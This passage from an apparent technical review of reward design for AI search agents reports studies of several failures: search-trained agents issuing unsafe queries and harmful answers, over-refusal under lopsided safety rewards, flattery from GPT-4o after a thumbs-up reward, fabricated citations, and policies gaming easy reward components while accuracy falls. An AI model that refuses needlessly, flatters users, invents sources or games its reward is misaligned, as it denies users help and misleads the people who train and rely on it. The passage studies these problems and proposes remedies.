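| Retrieved documents for every request | 44.3 | 51.0 | 87.3 | 48.8 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| Search agent before training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Search agent trained for correct answers only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
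| Search agent trained with SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |

On RRB and StrongREJECT, access to search raised the harmful rate more than the training that followed did. Training for correct answers added another 3 to 9 percentage points across the three sets. This training had a larger effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose harmful rate on RRB rose from 39.8% to 51.4%.

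After this training, the 7B agent searched more often, and more of its searches were unsafe. On RRB and StrongREJECT, agents gave harmful answers most often when they had sent at least one unsafe query. This is only a correlation, since a request that leads to an unsafe query might have led to a harmful answer anyway.

Training for usefulness does not always increase harm. The runs in the table used PPO, but a preprint of the same study, *SafeSearch* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), also includes runs with GRPO. In those runs, training for correct answers alone lowered all three of the 7B agent's harmful rates, to 23.0%, 20.0% and 78.8%. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) also found that search-trained models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before, though their safety was easier to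 break.

### A reward for answers and search queries

SafeSearch trains on a mixture of 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 harmful requests. The reward for factual questions is unchanged. For harmful requests, an LLM judge scores the final answer and each search query separately:

- An unsafe answer scores −1.5. A safe one scores between 1 and 4 for helpfulness, where 1 is a bare refusal and 4 is a full answer.
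- A safe query scores +1 and an unsafe one −3.5. Each later query counts for 10% less than the one before.

For an answer in the correct format, these combine as follows:

safety reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × sum of query scores)

In one test, the agents were asked for the most effective methods of discrimination. An agent trained without the query scores searched for common methods of discrimination and gave a harmful answer. Under the full formula, the search and answer together would earn 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), or about −0.77. The SafeSearch agent searched for ways to combat discrimination and gave a constructive answer. If the judge rated that answer 3, the reward would be 0.5 × (3 + 0.01), or about 1.51. A bare refusal without a search earns 0.5.

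The query scores contribute very little to the total, yet removing them raised the harmful rate from 6.7% to 10.2% on RRB and from 15.6% to 23.8% on WildTeaming. The training program assigns each query's score at the end of that query, so PPO can link the score to the search that produced it, which may explain the effect.

Compared with training for correct answers alone, SafeSearch cut harmful answers by about 80% to 90% without hurting question answering. It also reduced the share of harmful requests on which the agent searched, from between 62.5% and 72.8% to between 4.9% and 21.8%. When Zhan and colleagues instead blocked unsafe queries by the agent trained only for correct answers, its harmful rate on RRB fell only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents helped even less.

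The size of the improvement is uncertain. The preprint reports rates of harmful answers of 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9% for the same 7B model trained with PPO. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later reported much higher rates for SafeSearch, at 18.7%, 17.9% and 23.4%. On another model, Llama 3.1 8B, SafeSearch gave more harmful answers than the untrained agent on two of the three sets. Shen and colleagues used a different judge and were promoting a rival method, so their figures aren't conclusive either. In addition, Zhan and colleagues' agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains less dangerous material than the open web.

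COMPASS, the rival method, corrects individual steps. It generates many multi-step attacks on a search agent, finds the first risky step in each successful attack, and trains the model to prefer a safer alternative at that point. The risky step can be a query or a reasoning step. On Qwen, the average harmful rate was 18.0% for COMPASS and 20.0% for SafeSearch. On Llama, it was 14.6% for COMPASS and 24.8% for SafeSearch. Training COMPASS required only 2,000 harmful requests.

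### Safe-completions

SafeSearch's helpfulness scale comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse, so their behaviour depended heavily on wording. For example, o3 supplied the details of a circuit to ignite pyrotechnic material when a user asked in neutral technical language, but refused when the user asked more bluntly.

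Safe-completions training scores the content of the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that complies fully with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline ones. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Because the two scores are multiplied, an answer that severely violates the policy gets a total of 0, however helpful it is.

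The table compares this rule with a simple form of refusal training, using invented scores for an ambiguous request where a detailed answer would be dangerous.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Safe-completions reward | Refusal training, request judged acceptable | Refusal training, request judged unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
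| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Refusal training rewards a dangerous answer if the system misjudges the request, and it treats a flat refusal the same as one that offers alternatives. Safe-completions training favours the refusal with alternatives and does not require the system to determine what the user intended. For example, GPT-5 responded to the pyrotechnics question by withholding the figures and pointing to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

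Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completions training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, while safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. On malicious requests, safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale, because the model offered advice and alternatives instead of bare refusals.

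Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completions model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

These tests did not include search agents. The reward depends only on the user's prompt and the final answer, so an agent could send a dangerous query and still earn the full reward if its answer is safe. SafeSearch adds a score for the query.

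### Over-refusal

The easiest way to satisfy a safety score is to refuse too much. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately lopsided reward for models that handle images and text. On ambiguous requests, a refusal earned 2.0 and an answer only 0.5, whatever the image showed, so a policy that maximises this reward refuses them all.

A safety reward can easily encourage an agent to refuse even when the documents contain enough evidence to answer. In one version of SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues removed the helpfulness scale and gave every safe answer a score of 4. A bare refusal then earned the maximum score, and a fuller answer only added the risk of being judged unsafe. On WildTeaming, the harmful rate fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, but the average helpfulness of safe answers also fell, from 2.60 to 1.84. Removing the query scores as well cut the harmful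 rate to 5.9%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have chosen this version, even though the agent had almost stopped searching.

To measure over-refusal directly, they used 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that can look harmful.

| Qwen2.5-7B search agent | Refusal rate on OR-Bench |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.4% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 1.0% |
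| SafeSearch | 12.1% |
| SafeSearch without the helpfulness scale | 27.3% |

The helpfulness scale more than halved the refusal rate, though SafeSearch still refused more often than the untrained agent. SafeSearch offered useful alternatives in some of these refusals, so the refusal rate may overstate the problem.

The two reward rules discourage refusal to different degrees. Under SafeSearch, a bare refusal receives 1 before scaling, while a full answer receives 4 if the judge considers it safe and −1.5 if not. Ignoring the small query scores, a full answer scores higher on average than a refusal until the risk of an unsafe verdict reaches about 55%. Safe-completions training gives a bare refusal almost nothing, so it encourages even riskier attempts when refusal is the only alternative. Both designs therefore depend on rewarding safe responses that fall between refusing and answering in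 full. Under SafeSearch, a safe alternative with a score of 3 beats the full answer on average once the risk exceeds about 18%.

That protection depends on the judge's ability to recognise real help. A policy could raise its score by attaching the same general advice to every refusal. SafeSearch shows a possible sign of this. The judge used in training rated SafeSearch's safe answers to RRB requests more helpful than those of the agent trained for correct answers, at 2.76 against 2.55. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed the large safety improvement but rated SafeSearch's answers slightly less helpful, at 2.27 against 2.38.

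Researchers disagree on how far models should move away from refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes that models keep refusing the same requests but make their refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Safety in RedNote's reward

Wu and colleagues promise safety and policy compliance, yet none of the nine hard criteria in their appendix is a separate check for harmful content:

| Group | Criteria |
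| --- | --- |
| Grounding | No obvious hallucination in the first sentence; no hallucinated claims; correct background knowledge; proper refusal when evidence is missing |
| Basic quality | No internal contradictions; no gibberish or very poor text; no strong repetition or contradiction across turns |
| Format | Correct structure; acceptable length |

None of the eleven soft criteria covers safety either. In the paper's example of a safety guarantee, the baseline makes a mistake about a succulent that could cause harm, but a grounding check can catch it. The same check would approve an accurate guide to tracking someone without their consent. As published, the criteria do not clearly favor a harmless answer over an equally well-supported harmful one during training.

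RedNote's search may still be safe. The company may filter queries, documents or finished answers outside the reward. A judge's detailed instructions may also cover harmful content under another heading, or the appendix may omit a safety check that exists. Human annotators score safety when RedNote calibrates its judges, and a daily human audit counts safety risks among severe failures.

Wu and colleagues also report no separate test of how SearchLLM responds to harmful requests. This matters because SearchLLM receives documents for every request, and in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the most harmful answers when it did too. A query score like SafeSearch's would not directly help SearchLLM, because a separate system retrieves its documents. RedNote would need a safety score for the answer itself, or a filter outside the model.

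## User alignment: what users prefer and what that rewards

An answer can be well supported and harmless but still useless to the person who asked, like Answer C, the needless refusal about the succulent. To discourage such answers, developers add scores for usefulness to the reward. They often call this aim user alignment, meaning that answers should fit what users want. Developers can rarely see whether an answer helped, so they have to score something easier to collect, such as votes, expert ratings or clicks. These measures can favour quite different answers.

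### Four meanings of user alignment

The most demanding meaning of user alignment is that answers help. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes success as users leaving with their task done, and contrasts this with time spent and clicks. Search companies seldom learn whether an answer helped. The succulent's owner will need a few weeks to find out whether the treatment worked, and has little reason to report back. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is easier to measure but only indirectly related to whether answers help.

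User alignment can also mean giving users what they say they prefer or what their behaviour suggests they prefer. In *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) distinguish explicit feedback, such as ratings and likes, from implicit feedback, such as clicks, views, purchases and further queries.

In the remaining sense of user alignment, experts judge answers on the user's behalf. RedNote's developers calibrate their LLM judges against two groups of expert annotators. One group sees only the query and the answer, as a user would. The other also sees the judge's reasoning and the cited evidence. Wu and colleagues added this second group to catch false statements that sound plausible, so they evidently expect a reader who sees only the answer to miss some of them.

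Each meaning has its own way of going wrong. The answers below are invented.

| What developers try to satisfy | Possible measure | An answer that scores well and serves the owner badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's real interest | A later check on whether the bumps have gone | "Cut off every leaf", which removes the bumps and ruins the plant |
| The user's stated preference | Votes or a thumbs-up | Answer B, which is rich and confident but recommends antibiotics |
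| Experts' preference | Ratings against written guidelines | An accurate survey of leaf diseases, when the owner is in a shop and needs the name of one product |
| The user's behaviour | Reading time, clicks or repeated searches | A rambling answer that takes a long time to read, or a wrong one so confident that the owner stops searching |

User behaviour is especially hard to interpret. A long reading time can come from interest or confusion, and a user who doesn't search again may be satisfied or misled. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. A developer can't tell from those clicks whether the answers deserved that trust.

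Experts avoid some of these problems, but their preferences may differ from users'. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, based on their work on Meta's chatbot, that annotators who follow fixed guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. In one small comparison of 100 pairs of answers from AI search tools, three experts agreed with the original user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because only the user knows why they asked the question.

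### Users' votes and the number of citations

That comparison comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of what people prefer in AI search answers. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, visitors to a website typed in their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous search models side by side, and could vote for one. The dataset has 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups.

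To find out which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise contests into scores. With an added feature, such as the number of citations, it takes this form:

log-odds that answer 1 wins = strength of model 1 − strength of model 2 + β × difference in the feature

Normalising the difference makes features on different scales comparable. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tended to win, after allowing for which models wrote them.

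| Feature | β |
| --- | --- |
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant |

A one-unit lead in citation count multiplied a response's odds of winning by about 1.23. More surprisingly, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones.

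The figures for supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations. For each claim, a pipeline built on language models fetched the cited page and classified the citation. Besides random links, the irrelevant group includes sources on a related subject and claims that differ subtly from the source, which a user could easily miss. The result for contradicting citations is hard to interpret, because users may not have noticed the contradictions, or the sample may have been too small to show a penalty.

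Users' preferences did not depend only on the number of citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, won most often but cited fewer sources than comparable models. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and can be out of date for news. These results are all correlations, so users may have voted for heavily cited answers because of some other feature of those answers.

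Li and Aral's randomised experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is sufficient on its own. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine set queries, on topics such as vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others without. The links raised trust and willingness to share as much when they were broken, invalid or made up as when they were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a similar result by attaching zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among participants who checked them, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

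A reward trained on such votes could easily teach a policy to add links whether or not they support its claims, because an irrelevant link would raise the predicted preference about as much as a supporting one. A citation reward like DR Tulu's counters this by checking each source against its claim, which most users don't do.

Rewarding trust could also train a model not to show uncertainty. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting showing the model's confidence in each passage of an answer reduced trust, whether the confidence was high or low. Training on trust ratings would therefore discourage a feature that could help users decide which claims to check.

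### Does training teach models to invent citations?

If people favour answers with more citations, training on their preferences might lead a model to make citations up. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* The main rival explanation is that a model invents a reference because it cannot recall a real one. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and methods before querying any model.

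The test has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third ask for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works, and a third for works that do not exist. The models answered from memory, without retrieved evidence.

Naboulsi compared twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints come from three families of open models. Each family has a base checkpoint, trained only to predict text, and one checkpoint from after each of three later stages, together called post-training. These stages are supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and a final stage that uses reinforcement learning in two of the families. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, making fifteen.

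Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. A program looked up the citations in databases of papers and court cases, and an LLM judge with web access checked the doubtful ones.

#### The effect of asking for citations

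The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, among the original twelve | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| Post-trained, among the original twelve | 34.18% | 73.70% |
| Base, among all fifteen | 11.87% | 10.08% |
| Post-trained, among all fifteen | 35.16% | 74.91% |

Across twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference (the interaction) of 47.8 points. With fifteen checkpoints, the interaction was 41.5 points. The effect appeared in all three fields.

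Base models often ignored the request and cited nothing, so their low figures do not mean that they were more careful. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three added checkpoints, did cite heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The rise in post-trained models is therefore the more dependable result.

A request for citations might also produce longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. But length alone cannot explain the effect, because post-trained models fabricated citations in about 74% of answers when asked for citations and about 45% when asked for a longer answer, a gap of 28.4 points.

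These figures are corrected because the registered method accepted any citation that the databases appeared to confirm, and a blind check of 20 such citations found that 8 were fabricated. Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 of these citations and reported results with and without the correction. Without it, the gap from the length test shrinks to 12.6 points and the 47.8-point interaction to 33.5. The conclusions are the same, but the exact rates are uncertain. The judge's verdicts of fabrication were correct about 80% of the time, and Naboulsi alone supplied the labels used to check them.

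#### A scorer that counts sources

Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. After training on answers from one set of models, it picked the post-trained answer over the base answer 86% of the time for a different model family.

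Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers, the rate fell to 51.6%, where 50% would mean no preference, and most of those pairs were ties. The experiment therefore shows that a scorer which counts sources without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more. It does not show that references score higher because they look convincing. The study did not examine whether any developer trained these models with such a scorer.

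#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi's registered prediction was that if models fabricate because of a reward, post-training should raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure works. Models can't recall those works, so the reward would especially favor inventing one. A model that simply couldn't recall references should behave much the same on obscure and non-existent works.

Fabrication on questions about obscure works rose from 4.8% to 56.7% across twelve training checkpoints, but it also rose steeply on questions about well-known works. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by 1.09 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the predicted difference did not hold.

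With twelve checkpoints, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance rose to 83%, and the ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction. This is reasonably good evidence against the predicted pattern, although the chance of detection was only 69% at the stricter threshold Naboulsi used to allow for multiple tests.

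The timing of the rise in fabrication also fits poorly with the reward-hacking explanation. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to copy example answers and receive no reward. Rewards might still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models or people who favoured heavily cited text.

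Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that this is "not proven". Post-trained models may instead be following instructions more readily, so that when told to provide two sources, they provide two whether or not they know any. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

In a further experiment, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model distinguished the model's fabricated citations from its real ones fairly well, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to recognise true and false statements in general could not tell the citations apart. Naboulsi concludes only that the activations contain a usable signal, not that the model knows which citations are fake.

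It is unclear how much of this carries over to generative search. A search system can compare each citation with its list of retrieved documents, so an invented source is easy to catch. The more likely failure is citing a real document that does not support the claim, and Naboulsi's judge never assigned the label for that error. Naboulsi lists tests with retrieval as future work and notes an earlier finding that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time despite having a case database to search.

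### User feedback as a reward

Two companies have described what happened when they included user feedback in the reward for general chatbots, and in both cases the users' approval was real.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

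The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finds these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

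Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when live tests look good. This case complicates the argument that experts are a poor substitute for users, since the experts' vague impression was a better guide than the users' approval.

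Han and colleagues varied the weight given to user feedback in training. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which happens for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot. Each version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

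In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The replies became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell further as the weight increased, and safety scores fell in both versions. With too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to end replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one.

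A more accurate reward model would probably not have prevented this. The model's average predictions already correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but hearts mostly measure a positive tone. The model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

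### Clicks and purchases in shopping search

Shopping sites have used behaviour as a training signal for longer, and their experience is relevant to RedNote's work. *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the search model of the shopping service on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model generates product identifiers instead of written answers, so it can't use wording or citations to impress users. But it can still learn to favour products that attract clicks without matching the query.

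The previous version learned from a separate reward model trained on past behaviour. Chen and colleagues considered that design vulnerable to reward hacking, because the reward model saw only a narrow sample of users and could overfit to it. They also wanted to avoid the hacking that comes from optimising a single measure of conversion, the rate at which searches lead to clicks or purchases. Their replacement adds three scores for each product:

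reward = click or purchase score + click-through score + relevance score

The first score rewards products that the user clicked or bought. The second is based on how often people click the product, and is limited to between 0 and 1 so that popular but irrelevant products cannot dominate. The third runs from 0 for an irrelevant product to 3 for an excellent match.

In live tests against the previous version, the click-through rate on products rose by 3.98% and orders rose by 2.11%. Relevance, rated manually on 3,200 pairs of queries and products, rose by 1.65%. An intermediate version, without the new preference training, had raised click-through rate by 2.59% and relevance by 1.01%. Clicks and relevance both rose, which is encouraging because reward hacking would tend to raise one at the expense of the other.

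The paper doesn't directly measure reward hacking. Doing so would require training the same model on a conversion measure alone and checking whether clicks rose while relevance fell. The offline comparison with the older reward system doesn't measure it either, because it scores how well each model predicts clicks and orders.

A platform can also change what such a score measures. During a shopping festival, Kuaishou's developers added 1 to the relevance scores of new merchants' products to give those merchants more exposure. The products moved to significantly higher positions. A merely related product from a new merchant could now get the same relevance score as an excellent match from an established one.

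Adding the scores also lets popularity make up for poor relevance. The paper lists values of 3 for a purchase and 4 for a click, although it describes purchases as the stronger signal, so the two values may be swapped. Even if a click is worth only 3, an eye-catching product unrelated to the query earns 3.9 when the user clicks it, given a click-through score of 0.9 and a relevance score of 0. An excellent match that the user did not click, with a click-through score of 0.1, earns 3.1.

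## Hard constraints and soft objectives: why a weighted sum confuses them

In a weighted sum, points earned on some requirements can make up for a failure on another, which is called compensation. This is how an irrelevant product can outscore an excellent match in Kuaishou's shopping search. A shopper can scroll past an irrelevant product, but the owner of the succulent can't tell from a well-written answer that the diagnosis is wrong.

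Strengths elsewhere in an answer can make up for a weak score on a soft objective, but not for a failed hard constraint. To tell the two apart, a developer can imagine an answer that fails one requirement and is perfect in every other way, then decide whether users should see it. Users should not see an answer that recommends antibiotics for a fungal infection, however well it reads, so grounding is a hard constraint. An answer that repeats itself once is still worth showing, so avoiding repetition is a soft objective.

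### RedNote's twenty criteria

Wu and colleagues call SearchLLM's hard criteria bottom-line constraints and its soft ones behavioral objectives. The nine hard criteria, listed earlier, cover grounding, basic quality and format. Rules check the two format criteria, structure and length, and LLM judges score the other seven. LLM judges also score all eleven soft criteria:

| Group | Soft criteria |
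| --- | --- |
| Query | Addresses the question asked; plans well under uncertainty |
| Evidence | Chosen documents help answer the question; do not strongly conflict; are not irrelevant; cover main and secondary needs; are diverse |
| Richness | Varied claims |
| Usability | Little off-topic content; main answer early; no severe repetition |

Some of RedNote's choices about which criteria are hard constraints are debatable. For example, length is a hard constraint, yet a correct answer that runs slightly over the limit is still useful. The choice makes more sense for extremes, such as an answer that fills several phone screens. The criterion requires only that length fall within an acceptable range, and the soft criteria cover finer judgements about wordiness.

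Conflicting evidence is a soft criterion in the list. That makes sense for choosing documents, since an answer can still handle a disagreement between them well, but resolving the conflict wrongly is a hard failing. RedNote's developers seem to recognise that this criterion is close to the boundary between soft and hard. They validate its judge against pass-or-fail labels, as they do for hard constraints, whereas they validate most soft criteria by comparing pairs of answers.

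Treating "addresses the question" as a soft criterion is harder to justify, because an answer to a different question is useless however rich and well sourced it is. But an answer to part of the question may be worth showing, so developers could split the criterion into a hard minimum and a soft score above it.

### The wrong answer wins

Suppose developers ignore the distinction and average all six scores from the succulent example with equal weights. Answer A is brief and correct, B is rich but wrong, and C is a needless refusal.

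| Answer | Grounding | Format | Four soft scores, added up | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.83 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

B scores 0.8 points lower than A on grounding but 1.4 points higher on the soft scores. In a GRPO group that contains only answers like A and B, training would therefore make the correct answers less likely.

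A larger weight on grounding would fix this case. If the other five scores each have a weight of 1, A wins once grounding has a weight above 1.75. But the required weight depends on the number of soft scores and the severity of the error, so a weight that is high enough for one query can easily be too low for another. With eleven soft scores instead of four, and the same gap on each, the required weight rises to about 4.8. With four soft scores and a milder error, for which the judge gives B 0.8 on grounding, it rises to 7.

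The problem grows with the number of soft criteria. If RedNote averaged its twenty criteria equally, a complete failure on one hard constraint would lower the total score by 0.05. A policy could offset that drop by raising each of the eleven soft scores by about 0.09.

### Why training can neglect the harder requirement

The example shows that a weighted sum can rank two answers wrongly. Whether training will exploit this depends partly on how hard each requirement is to meet. To diagnose the succulent, the model has to read several posts, notice that they disagree and decide which to believe. Adding headings and a care schedule takes almost no new skill.

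A weighted sum ignores this difference. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the policy meets each criterion, then:

average reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's weight to the reward, no matter how hard the improvement was or what else is wrong with the answer. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can add as much to the reward as reminding them to stay hydrated. Verma calls such a sum "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". Verma's own search agent lost accuracy while its reward rose.

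Training tends to raise the easy parts of the reward first, because GRPO can reinforce only what some answers in a group already do. Almost every group contains some tidy answers, while groups on hard queries may contain no correct ones. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from mathematics, where the reward was an equally weighted sum of correctness, format and length control. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the share of correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as short, well-formatted wrong answers became dominant. By then few groups contained a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

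Training can therefore neglect the hard requirement, but will not necessarily do so. A policy might collect the easy points first and then learn to earn the difficult ones, especially if one answer can satisfy both requirements. For this reason, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its version as an argument about what the reward favours, not as a proof of where training ends up.

### A theorem about two rewards

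Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, supply such a proof for a simplified case. A policy responds to one prompt and can earn a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary reward, such as brevity. Each is either 1 or 0. The policy has three possible behaviours:

- An idle behaviour earns nothing.
- Pursuing the secondary reward always earns it, and with probability η also earns the primary reward.
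- Pursuing the primary reward earns both with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

η describes how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ describes how often attempts that don't earn both rewards still succeed at the primary task.

The theorem has these premises:

- The rule for combining the rewards is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged.
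- One success earns more than none, and two successes earn at least as much as one.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- The policy starts with some chance of each behaviour, and each training step applies GRPO's average update, without the randomness of real sampling.

Under these premises, the probability of pursuing the secondary reward approaches 1. This holds even if the policy initially prefers the primary reward.

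The proof compares the two useful behaviours. With probability η both earn both rewards, so they tie. The rest of the time, pursuing the secondary reward always brings one success, while pursuing the primary reward brings one success only with probability ρ. With a plain sum, the average rewards therefore differ by:

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. In GRPO, raising one answer's reward while the other rewards in the group stay the same never lowers that answer's advantage. Pursuing the secondary reward therefore has the higher average advantage throughout training. Li and colleagues then show that the idle behaviour dies out and the secondary behaviour gradually displaces the primary one.

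The numerical example sets ρ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, so the policy usually succeeds when it attempts the primary task. Even so, pursuing the secondary reward gives a slightly higher average sum, 1.10 against 1.01. At the start, the policy is idle 50% of the time, pursues the primary reward 45% of the time and pursues the secondary reward 5% of the time. Primary attempts increase at first as idleness declines. The policy then shifts to the secondary reward, which it pursues more than 99% of the time after about 10,000 updates.

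Suppose the true value of a response is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the secondary one. The policy that training produces is worth 0.19 on average, while a policy that always pursued the primary reward would be worth 0.83. More generally, if developers truly value the two rewards at w_P and w_A, where w_P is larger, the takeover makes responses worse exactly when ρ × w_P exceeds w_A. If attempts at the primary reward almost always fail, pursuing the secondary reward might be better.

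The theorem describes the eventual outcome, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. With some settings of η and ρ, the takeover needs about a million updates. The result also depends on the secondary reward being easier to earn. When ρ equals 1, neither useful behaviour has an advantage, and whichever starts ahead takes over.

### Crediting the secondary reward only after the primary one

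Li and colleagues' remedy gives no credit for the secondary reward unless the response has earned the primary one:

reward = primary × (1 + λ × secondary) ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ set to 1, a response that earns both rewards scores 1, and one that earns only the primary reward scores 0.5. A response that earns only the secondary reward scores 0, the same as one that earns nothing. This is a simple gate, a rule that reduces or cancels the credit for other qualities when a response fails a hard constraint. In the numerical case, the average reward becomes 0.10 for pursuing the secondary reward and about 0.51 for pursuing the primary one. Li and colleagues prove that training then settles on the primary behaviour for any positive λ, provided ρ is above 0 and η below 1.

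A developer has to decide which reward is primary. The researchers train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the policy least, because they assume that a large change suggests a shortcut. The primary reward was correctness in every setting they tried. RedNote's developers can skip this step because they specify their hard constraints themselves.

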